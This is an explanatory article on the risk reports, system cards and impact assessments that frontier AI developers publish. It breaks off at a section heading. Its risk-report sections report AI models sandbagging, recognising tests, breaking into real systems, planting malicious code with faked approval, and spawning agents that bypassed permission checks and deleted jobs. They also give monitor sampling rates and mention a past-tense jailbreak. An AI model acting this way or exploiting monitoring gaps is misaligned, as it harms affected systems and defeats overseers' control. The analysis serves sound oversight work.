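# Public risk and impact assessment reports for general-purpose AI models

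## General-purpose AI models and the reports published about them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many kinds of product. Large language models are the best-known example, and a single one can draft a contract, write software, translate a leaflet and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable of these models, publish documents about the harm their models could do and the steps they take to prevent it. These documents have different purposes but similar names, so a reader who confuses them can mistake a test score for an assurance of safety.

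### Why one model's faults reach many products

Developers train a general-purpose model on a very large body of text, images or other data, refine it with further training, and then combine it with other software to make a product people can use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this product a system, to distinguish it from the model inside it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a common comparison, likening the model to an engine that needs a car built around it.

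A small number of general-purpose AI models, most of them from the United States and China, now underpin products in healthcare, finance and education. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. For example, researchers have found that users can sometimes get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A company that builds a tutoring app on a model with this weakness inherits it unless the company adds its own defence.

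A model's errors of judgement also spread to the products built on it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated bias and correlated failures among the factors that could make harm severe. If three employers screen applicants with products built on the same model, an applicant whom the model misjudges faces the same error at all three. Switching to another developer's model may not help much, since separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Fixing a model already in use is also difficult, because changing it disrupts the products that rely on it.

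Product makers, users and officials have good reason to learn about a model's faults before they depend on it, but few of them can investigate for themselves. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so most of them cannot afford to replicate one independently. Much of what they know about a model comes from its developer.

### What each document is for

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Most of the documents below draw on evaluations. Suppose a developer gives a new model 100 tasks that each require breaking into a computer system, and the model completes 70. That score alone doesn't establish whether the model is safe to release, or who would be harmed if it were not. The table shows how four kinds of document would treat this invented case.

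| Document | What a reader can learn from it | In the example | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the developer will do | "If a model could substantially help an unskilled attacker, we will add safeguards before release" | Ahead of the models it covers, with later revisions |
| System card | What the developer measured | "The model completed 70 of 100 break-in tasks" | With a new model |
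| Risk report | What the developer concludes | "This model could help an unskilled attacker, but our safeguards make that unlikely" | At intervals, or for a particular model |
| Impact assessment | Who is affected, and how | "Small hospitals will bear most of the attacks" | Varies |

A safety framework is a standing policy on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks across all its models, including future ones. Many frameworks rest on if-then commitments, under which the developer applies a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated level of capability. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI required safeguards for models with "high" capability in areas such as cybersecurity, and Meta undertook not to release a model that it rated a "high" risk. A framework alone does not show whether a particular model is dangerous. Developers also revise their frameworks,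 so it matters which version applied at the time. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Despite its name, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) is a set of proposals for governments, not a policy for its own models.

In a system card, a developer reports its evaluations of a particular model or release, the model's limits and the safeguards around it. A recent Claude card, reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), has sections on subjects as varied as biological threats, cyber capability, influence campaigns and the welfare of the model itself. Developers use different names for these documents. Google calls its documents model cards, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" that serve much the same purpose. Sidhpurwala and colleagues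 note that Meta has used the name "system card" for explanations of how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see.

A score in a system card may not accurately measure a model's capabilities. Some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, and in experiments some have underperformed on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Even an accurate score does not establish what level of capability is acceptable. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for bringing together published test results, deliberately omits that judgement because the right threshold depends on the use and the jurisdiction.

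In a risk report, the developer makes that judgement and defends it, arguing from evidence to a conclusion about residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. To conclude from 70 completed tasks that a harm is "unlikely", the developer needs a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could come about. The threat model covers who would attack, what they could already do without the model, which step the model would make easier, and whether the safeguards would stop them there. For example, the section on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised as a series of numbered claims, from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to an overall assessment of risk. Such a report resembles what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably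 safe in a given setting, except that a developer may conclude in a risk report that the risk is high.

Anthropic's current models show why capability and risk need to be assessed separately. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. The company offers Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and restricts Mythos to organisations it has approved. A single set of scores on hacking tests could describe both, but the residual risk has to be worked out for each because the safeguards and users differ.

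Real documents do not keep to these boundaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier 5.1 versions contains test results, but also the company's judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". Anthropic gave incidents during cybersecurity evaluations as the reason. It is safest to classify each statement rather than the whole document, because results, promises and conclusions need different kinds of support.

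In an impact assessment, the developer or someone else starts from the people affected and sets out what a model does to individuals, groups, work, rights and the environment. Barrett and colleagues divide these effects into those on individuals, such as their health or fundamental rights, those on especially exposed groups, and those on society. In the running example, the assessor would ask which organisations have old software and no security staff, and what happens to patients when a small hospital loses its records for a week. Ordinary attacks on such hospitals could become more common even if the developer is right that its model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe.

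Impact assessment also covers normal use, where nobody attacks the model and no safeguard fails. A model that works as intended may still reduce the demand for junior writers. Anthropic limits its safety framework to catastrophic risks, so its risk reports are not meant to cover such effects. It leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal effects. The legal sense of the term is narrower. The EU AI Act requires certain organisations that deploy a system, not the developer of the underlying model, to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" for some high-risk uses.

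### From model cards to legal duties

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a short document to accompany a trained model, stating its intended uses and giving test results for different conditions and groups of people, for example by sex and skin type. The proposal came before today's general-purpose models, and *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Developers later expanded their reports to cover the system around the model, and OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023.

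Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September of that year. Eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Anthropic tried out risk reports in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and made regular risk reports part of its policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

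The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models started to apply in August 2025, with a Code of Practice to help providers show compliance. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. GovAI traces both laws in part to the frameworks that companies had already designed for themselves.

### The developer as its own reporter

Every document described above that the developer wrote involves a conflict of interest, because the developer holds the evidence and gains from a favourable reading.

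Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues find that much of this never becomes public. Companies also run internal models that are more capable than anything outsiders can try. Some of the secrecy is justified, for example to protect trade secrets or keep useful details from attackers, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company's reason is sound or merely convenient. Even officials can find it hard to get the underlying records. In September 2026 the US congressman Greg Casar complained to Anthropic that it had not released logs he had requested about cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and that it had failed to answer most of his questions in full (Casar, 2026).

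The company that develops a model also interprets the evidence about its risks. Under Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. The policy also provides for internal criticism and, in some circumstances, outside review. But the people who make the final decision also run a business that depends on releasing models.

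Developers have an incentive to find that risk is low, because a finding of high risk may delay a release or require costly safeguards while competitors carry on. Much of the harm from a wrong finding would fall on other people, such as the patients of the small hospital. If-then commitments strengthen this incentive, because the developer's own finding that a model has crossed a threshold triggers the delay or expense. The incentive matters more because it is hard to tell from a test whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

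A developer can publish a misleading report without lying, by choosing the tests on which its model looks safe, describing a weak safeguard in general terms or leaving out an awkward result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that developers have reason to disclose selectively, and treats this as a problem for any system that relies on disclosure. Critics use "safetywashing" to describe disclosure that creates an appearance of safety without improving safety. Length and completeness do little to prevent this. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing, when it shows only that they filled in the fields.

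A developer's report may not adequately support its own conclusion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined that section with access to some non-public material. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR's criticism concerned the argument, and the risk may still have been very low.

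Developers do sometimes publish bad news about themselves. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, disclosed that its filters against bioweapons misuse had been off for 11 months across 133 million exchanges with contractors, and downgraded the company's February verdict. This is the best case for self-reporting, since a company that cared only about looking good would have kept quiet. It also shows how much self-reporting depends on a company's willingness to look for problems and disclose them. In its proposals to governments, Anthropic itself writes that "self-assessment is not enough" and asks for a legal duty to engage independent evaluators. Without such a check, what a developer admits depends largely on how much harm it expects from disclosure, and on what customers, investors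 or a court could do to it if it stayed silent.

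## What a public risk report should contain

Outsiders cannot make a developer investigate its own models, but they can check whether the argument it publishes holds together. The argument in a risk report has six steps, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. Threat model: who or what could cause the harm, and by what route.
2. Capability evidence: whether the model can do what that route requires.
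3. Tendencies: how the model behaves when it has the chance to do harm.
4. Safeguards: what stands in the way, and how well it held up when people tested it.
5. Residual risk: how much risk remains.
6. Decision: what the developer did, and who decided.

### Threat models and capability tests

A threat model must be specific enough for readers to see what evidence would count against it. For the invented model that completed 70 of 100 break-in tasks, "The model might help hackers" is too vague to test. A testable version is "An attacker with no training could use the model to lock a small hospital's records for ransom," because readers can see which abilities matter and whom to compare the model with.

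The developer should also list the threats it left out and explain why. Anthropic does not treat offensive hacking as one of its core threats, so its August 2026 Risk Report has no chapter or rating for it. Yet a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), identifies hacking as the biggest single reason for changes in the document. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough.

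Capability evidence needs a precisely worded threshold to be measured against. Anthropic's policy treats AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81 rather than 18, because the gains compound.

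Much of what an outsider needs to interpret a score is dull detail that a developer can easily leave out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard developed with experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, lists such details for chemical and biological tests. Most of them apply equally well to tests for other dangers.

The developer should name the exact version it tested and say which safeguards were on. For example, Claude Fable 5 has biology safeguards that Anthropic lifted for Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model. If Fable scored badly on a biology test, that might just be because the safeguards worked, and the score would not show what a thief who copied the model could do with it.

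A score also depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Testers might give the model tools, more time, several attempts at each task or extra training to stop it refusing. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but nobody could have detected the omission from the scores alone.

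The number of tasks a model completes means little without a human baseline. A model that completes 70 tasks adds little for an unskilled attacker if untrained people with a search engine complete 65 of them, but a great deal if they complete only five. The developer should say how many people took part, what they already knew, and how much time and help they had. Comparing the model with experts instead shows whether it could replace scarce skill.

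Uncertainty depends partly on the number of tasks. If the 100 tasks are a fair sample of similar ones, a score of 70 is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 60 to 78 per cent. With 14 successes in 20 tasks, the range widens to about 48 to 85 per cent, which could easily include values on both sides of a threshold. These ranges account only for chance variation, not for weak elicitation or for tasks that differ from real attacks.

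A developer that runs 12 tests and publishes the eight most reassuring can mislead readers with accurate numbers. Developers should therefore list every test they ran, including those they abandoned, and give a reason for each result they withhold. They should also say how widely they searched for problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, and that staff discovered a fourth incident while preparing records for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. If Anthropic had not published both numbers, readers could not tell that the later result is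 stronger evidence that no similar incidents were missed.

Tests can also become too easy. Once a model completes nearly every task, a more capable successor has no room to score higher. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The developer then has to say what other evidence it is relying on and lower its confidence accordingly, as Anthropic did.

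### Models that recognise tests

To assess the risk that a model will misbehave of its own accord, the developer needs evidence of what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Evidence of its tendencies is harder to obtain, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than bad behaviour, and it is weaker still if the model often recognised that it was being tested.

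The developer should publish how often the model showed signs of recognising a test, whether it behaved differently when it did, and what testers did to make the situation realistic. These disclosures could still miss some cases, because a model might recognise a test without writing that it had. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covers test recognition under the claim that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of it. It belongs there because the rest of the evidence about the model's tendencies depends on that claim.

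In its August report, Anthropic argues that test recognition only partly undermines its assessments, though it lists as a limitation that recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe". Mowshowitz replies that recognition would undermine the assessment much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. This objection is strong because such a model would have the most reason to behave differently under observation, so evidence from aligned models is a poor guide to its behavior.

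A model can also do real harm while believing it is in a test. In all four incidents above, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found that a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and that Claude broke into real systems.

### Safeguards, residual risk and the decision

To check a safeguard, a reader needs to know where it operates, who tried to defeat it, for how long, and what they found. For example, a reader would need to know that Anthropic left its filters against bioweapons misuse off for contractors. According to *Reading It For The Cybers*, the same setting also switched off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so Anthropic had to search the surviving transcripts afterwards with another model. Apart from deliberate testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying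 misuse in them. This result is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than working filters would have produced.

The same commentary describes a better test. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The developer should also state what a safeguard is not designed to stop. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that its protections against model theft do not extend to the most capable state hackers, and says the same is true of every frontier developer.

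The developer then has to say how much risk is left, and whether that figure is absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total danger from the model. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose. A developer could truthfully call its marginal risk small even when the absolute risk is high. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is limited.

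The last step is deciding whether to release the model, restrict it, keep it for internal use or delay it. The report should state who made the decision, what benefits they weighed against the risk, and whether anyone with access to the evidence disagreed. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the assessment had any effect on what the company did.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Section 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, sets out what the company must include in each Risk Report. In substance, Anthropic has to provide:

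- how it chose which catastrophic threats to assess, and a description of each;
- for every model covered, the results of tests of capability and alignment, along with any other important evidence;
- the safeguards on each model, and how effective they are;
- the absolute risk that remains from each threat, and whether its models have crossed the policy's thresholds;
- an overall assessment of risk, and whether the benefits justify it;
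- its plans for monitoring and reducing the risks;
- what has changed since the last report, including temporary lapses in safeguards, decisions to use new models internally, and safety goals it missed.

The requirement to report lapses matters because a safeguard that a company described accurately in February may not be working in June. Anthropic must track and report any noteworthy difference between its practice and what it described.

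If Anthropic concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies continuing partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must also publish that comparison, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

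Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, describing the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. This is more current than its 2025 pilot report, which came out in October and relied largely on evidence up to 20 August. The company may redact material if it discloses that it did, and it must obtain full outside review only in certain circumstances.

The policy is much less specific about individual tests. It requires Anthropic to report results, but not the number of attempts, the human baseline or the margin of error. Anthropic could therefore satisfy every item on the list without giving readers enough information to interpret a score.

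### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

STREAM covers much of what Anthropic's policy leaves open. It asks a developer to explain how each test relates to a threat, how it built and graded the test, which model version it tested and how it elicited the model's abilities. The developer also reports performance, uncertainty and human baselines, and explains how it interpreted the results. It should state what score would have indicated a dangerous ability, so that readers can see whether it changed that threshold after seeing the result.

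However, the standard covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, and a developer could follow it fully without showing that its filters work or that anyone considered the results before release.

*Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) can help readers find and compare tests of many kinds, but it collects published results, so it cannot supply scores from tests that developers never disclosed. The scheme also sets no threshold, so a hospital and a regulator could read the same card and reasonably reach opposite decisions.

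The three sets of requirements work best together. STREAM makes an individual result interpretable, Evaluation Cards presents it alongside other results, and the kind of report Anthropic's policy describes connects it to safeguards and a decision.

### One threat followed through the August 2026 report

The most formal argument in Anthropic's latest published Risk Report concerns what it calls misalignment in high-stakes settings. The threat is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could, on its own initiative, use that access to tamper with systems or decisions, such as by altering the results of safety research, and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including the model hiding flaws in code, poisoning training data for future models, and copying itself to outside computers.

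Anthropic divides the misalignment that could lead down these routes into three kinds. Some it already knows about. Some might be unknown and pervasive, appearing across many situations, and some might be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only under particular conditions. For each kind, it calculates the risk as a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

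*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the ratings that Anthropic gives these factors.

| Misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with chance) | Low |

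Nobody has measured these factors. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but not obviously useful. The formula does help readers find where Anthropic moves from evidence to judgement.

For known misalignment, there is good evidence that the problem exists, because Anthropic has seen examples. Its view that the expected harm is low depends on interpreting those examples as models trying too hard to complete a task. When it published, it had not yet read the transcripts of a serious recent case. In that case, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on the internet, and Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. *Reading It For The Cybers* recounts that in the worst instance,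 the model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used a second account to fake approval for it.

Anthropic's argument about unknown misalignment depends almost entirely on its claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Its evidence is that, in tests, models were poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. Anthropic infers that if its models cannot hide misbehaviour, and it has seen no severe misbehaviour, there is probably none. The inference is reasonable only if the tests were sound. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

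The claim that safeguards would catch most of the harm depends on four further claims: a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, the company would notice at least one, and it would then stop the rest. Anthropic publishes figures that let outsiders examine the second and third. Its monitors check all the written reasoning from common agent software and 25 per cent of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools.

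If the monitor samples each action independently at a rate of 25 per cent, three harmful actions give it a better than even chance of sampling at least one. At 0.2 per cent, it would take almost 350 harmful actions, and the monitor would still have to recognise the sampled action as harmful. A long attempt may involve many actions, which makes it more likely that the monitor samples one. Even so, according to the security blogger, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating all happened in the traffic it samples at 0.2 per cent.

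Anthropic also has to argue that its eight routes cover the danger. The LessWrong post criticizes this argument as unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard and could think of no others. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had already prepared for the eight it listed, so its success against them is little evidence of how it would handle a route it had not foreseen. He also points out that the threat model excludes harm a model causes through carelessness, whereas most of the damage he saw in the events around OpenAI agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was incidental.

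Anthropic concludes that its argument about the covered routes supports a rating of "very low", but chooses "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz agrees with this judgement. He also notices that Anthropic separately rates the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model as "low". The overall risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been "very low" even without the added uncertainty.

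### Internal models and several models at once

The August report covers Model 2, which outsiders cannot use and Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic describes it as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. If Anthropic reported on risk only when it released a model, it might never have published anything about Model 2.

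Internal deployment can be riskier than public release in some ways. A model inside the company may have access to the code, data and computers that will produce its successors, and staff may use it with fewer restrictions. In one case Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic's monitors did not cover the agents, so it learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

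A company should therefore report which unreleased models it uses, what they have access to, how much of their activity it monitors, and what has gone wrong. Casar said Anthropic had left questions unanswered, including how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container (the closed-off environment meant to confine it).

Models also affect one another. Anthropic uses Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to monitor its internal traffic, so the safety of a newer model depends partly on what the older ones can detect. A report about the newer model alone could miss a weakness in its monitors, or a blind spot they all share. An older model may remain in use with weaker safeguards than the latest one, and a determined attacker will choose the easiest target.

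Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to cover every publicly deployed model. A report must also cover internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The main weakness is that Anthropic makes the determination itself.

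Regular reports also leave gaps. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, so it does not cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released afterwards. The policy requires a separate analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If the company finds that an internal model is significantly riskier, it has 30 days from that finding to produce the analysis.

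### Whether the report should state a conclusion

The argument for publishing a developer's judgement of the risk along with its results is that the developer has already judged the risk acceptable when it releases a model or uses it internally. If it publishes all its results but not that judgement, outsiders have to guess which results mattered and how much.

A stated conclusion also gives critics something to test. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no issue with how Anthropic presented the available evidence in its February 2026 report, but objected that the reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR could not have found that flaw in a table of scores. Because Anthropic wrote out its August argument, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) could later assess it for METR from the text of the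 internal version alone, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

The objection is that such conclusions are falsely precise. When a company multiplies several guesses and calls the answer "low", the label can look like a measurement, and busy readers may remember nothing else. *Reading It For The Cybers* treats the labels as the least interesting part of the August report and finds more value in the accounts of incidents, which make specific claims that someone could prove wrong. The LessWrong post calls many of the arguments "hand-wavy", though its author is glad Anthropic attempted them.

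This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 0.3 per cent, but a weaker reason to distrust a rough rating published with an explanation. Changes in rough ratings are also informative. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February. In April it called the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models", and in August it rated misalignment risk "low". A reader who doubts all of these ratings can still see that the company had become more worried, and can ask what it did in response.

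The objection does show that a label is not enough. A developer should say roughly what "low" means, ideally as a range of probabilities or a comparison with a familiar risk, and what evidence would lead it to change the rating. It should also report the rating its argument supports separately from the one it adopts, as Anthropic did in August. Anthropic chose the more cautious rating, but a company under commercial pressure could use the same discretion to adopt a lower rating than its argument supports.

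## What a public impact assessment should contain

An impact assessment covers effects that even a full and honest report on catastrophic threats could leave out, such as how well a model works in Portuguese or how much water its developer's data centres use.

Impact assessment was used in other fields before it was applied to AI. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, US federal agencies must examine the environmental effects of major projects, and the alternatives to them, before going ahead. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should similarly find out how their activities affect people's rights and consult the people concerned. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for EU-funded researchers, Mantelero (2026) traces the assessments in the EU AI Act to the UN principles.

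### The method in a single hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. The assessors first describe the system and its use: which messages it reads, what happens to those it marks as routine, and how soon a nurse sees them. They then list everyone it could affect. Besides patients and nurses, the list should include relatives who write on a patient's behalf and people who write in a second language.

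The assessors need to consult these people early enough for their answers to change the design. Nurses may know, for example, that frightened patients often play down their symptoms, which nobody would learn from the model's test scores.

The next step is to estimate how large each effect is and who bears it. If the model misses 2 per cent of urgent messages in English and 6 per cent in Portuguese, and one urgent message in ten is in Portuguese, it misses 2.4 per cent overall. Reporting only the overall figure would hide the fact that the miss rate is three times as high for Portuguese speakers.

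The hospital should then compare its plan with real alternatives, such as hiring another nurse, using the model only to move messages up the queue, or changing nothing. Without this comparison, the assessment can improve the plan's details but can't help the hospital decide whether to choose a different option. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of general-purpose models document the options they considered for reducing risk and their reasons for choosing among them.

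Finally, the assessors record each mitigation and who is responsible for it. After launch, they compare their estimates with what happened. If they find that the model misses 10 per cent of urgent messages in Portuguese, the hospital has to revise the assessment and perhaps withdraw the system.

### Three existing instruments

Canada has turned much of this method into a questionnaire. The Government of Canada (2025) applies its Directive on Automated Decision-Making to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. They must complete it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publish the final results in English and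 French. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The answers about risk are worth up to 169 points. The system is assigned to one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact, based on the percentage of those points it receives. Higher levels have stricter requirements for matters such as peer review and human involvement. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 points for mitigation, it takes 15 per cent off its risk score. This deduction would move a system with 90 risk points, or 53 per cent, from Level III to Level II.

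Under this scoring, consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could earn the full reduction with no points for consulting anyone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a question about risk makes a system look safer.

In Mantelero's method, researchers rate likelihood and severity separately for each right on a four-level scale without numbers, and they don't total or average the ratings across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). An improvement in access to healthcare therefore can't cancel out discrimination against some patients.

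Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires the fundamental rights impact assessment, binds public bodies and private organisations that provide public services when they deploy high-risk AI systems, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. It also binds organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the deployer to describe:

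- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect, and how it could harm them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Article 27 requires the deployer to complete the assessment before first use, update it when the facts change, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It does not require the deployer to consult the people affected, compare alternatives or publish the assessment.

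These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026, and the Council of the European Union (2026) cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission invites comments until 15 January 2027 on the draft questionnaire that deployers will have to use (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

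The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 follows the general method more closely. It is guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems, and it covers when to assess their impact, how to consider benefits and harms to individuals, groups and society, and what to document. A frontier developer could adopt it now, but it is voluntary and does not require anyone to publish the assessment.

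| Instrument | Whom it binds | Why it fits a general-purpose model poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | It concerns a particular administrative decision, and the developer of a general-purpose model has none to describe |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | It starts from a particular use in a particular setting, which the deployer chooses |
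| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it | It starts from a system's foreseeable uses, and a general-purpose model has too many to assess one by one |

A developer that filled in the Canadian questionnaire for a general-purpose model would have to leave many questions about clients and decisions unanswered, so the model would score low. A better approach is to assess the features the model carries into every product, then track its most common uses after release.

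### What a developer can know before release

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) distinguishes between effects that a developer can assess from the model itself and effects that depend on how people and institutions use it. Most subjects involve both kinds of effect.

| Subject | What the developer can publish at release | What it can learn only from use |
|---|---|---|
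| Bias | Test results for different groups and languages, and a list of languages it did not test | Whether biased answers cost people jobs or loans |
| Energy and water | Amounts used in training, and estimates for a typical request | Total consumption, which depends on how much people use the model |
| Data work | How many people labelled data or reviewed disturbing material, where, for what pay and with what support | How later complaints and content affect the workers who review them |
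| Jobs | Which work tasks the model can do | Whether employers hire fewer people |
| Mental health | How the model responds in simulated conversations with distressed users | Whether people feel better or worse after months of use |
| Elections | Whether it gives correct voting information, and how persuasive it is in experiments | Whether it changes turnout or votes |

Even the figures available at release can take work to obtain. A developer that rents computing power may not know where its model runs, which matters because the electricity supply and the need for cooling water vary by location. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some providers will not disclose even a data centre's postcode.

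Effects that appear only once people use a model are harder to measure because the developer needs a comparison group. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use it more. A developer could learn more by giving a new feature to a random half of its users first and surveying both halves over several months. Before release, the developer should state what it plans to measure and when it will report the results, so that it cannot quietly drop a study with an awkward result.

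### How often developers report these effects

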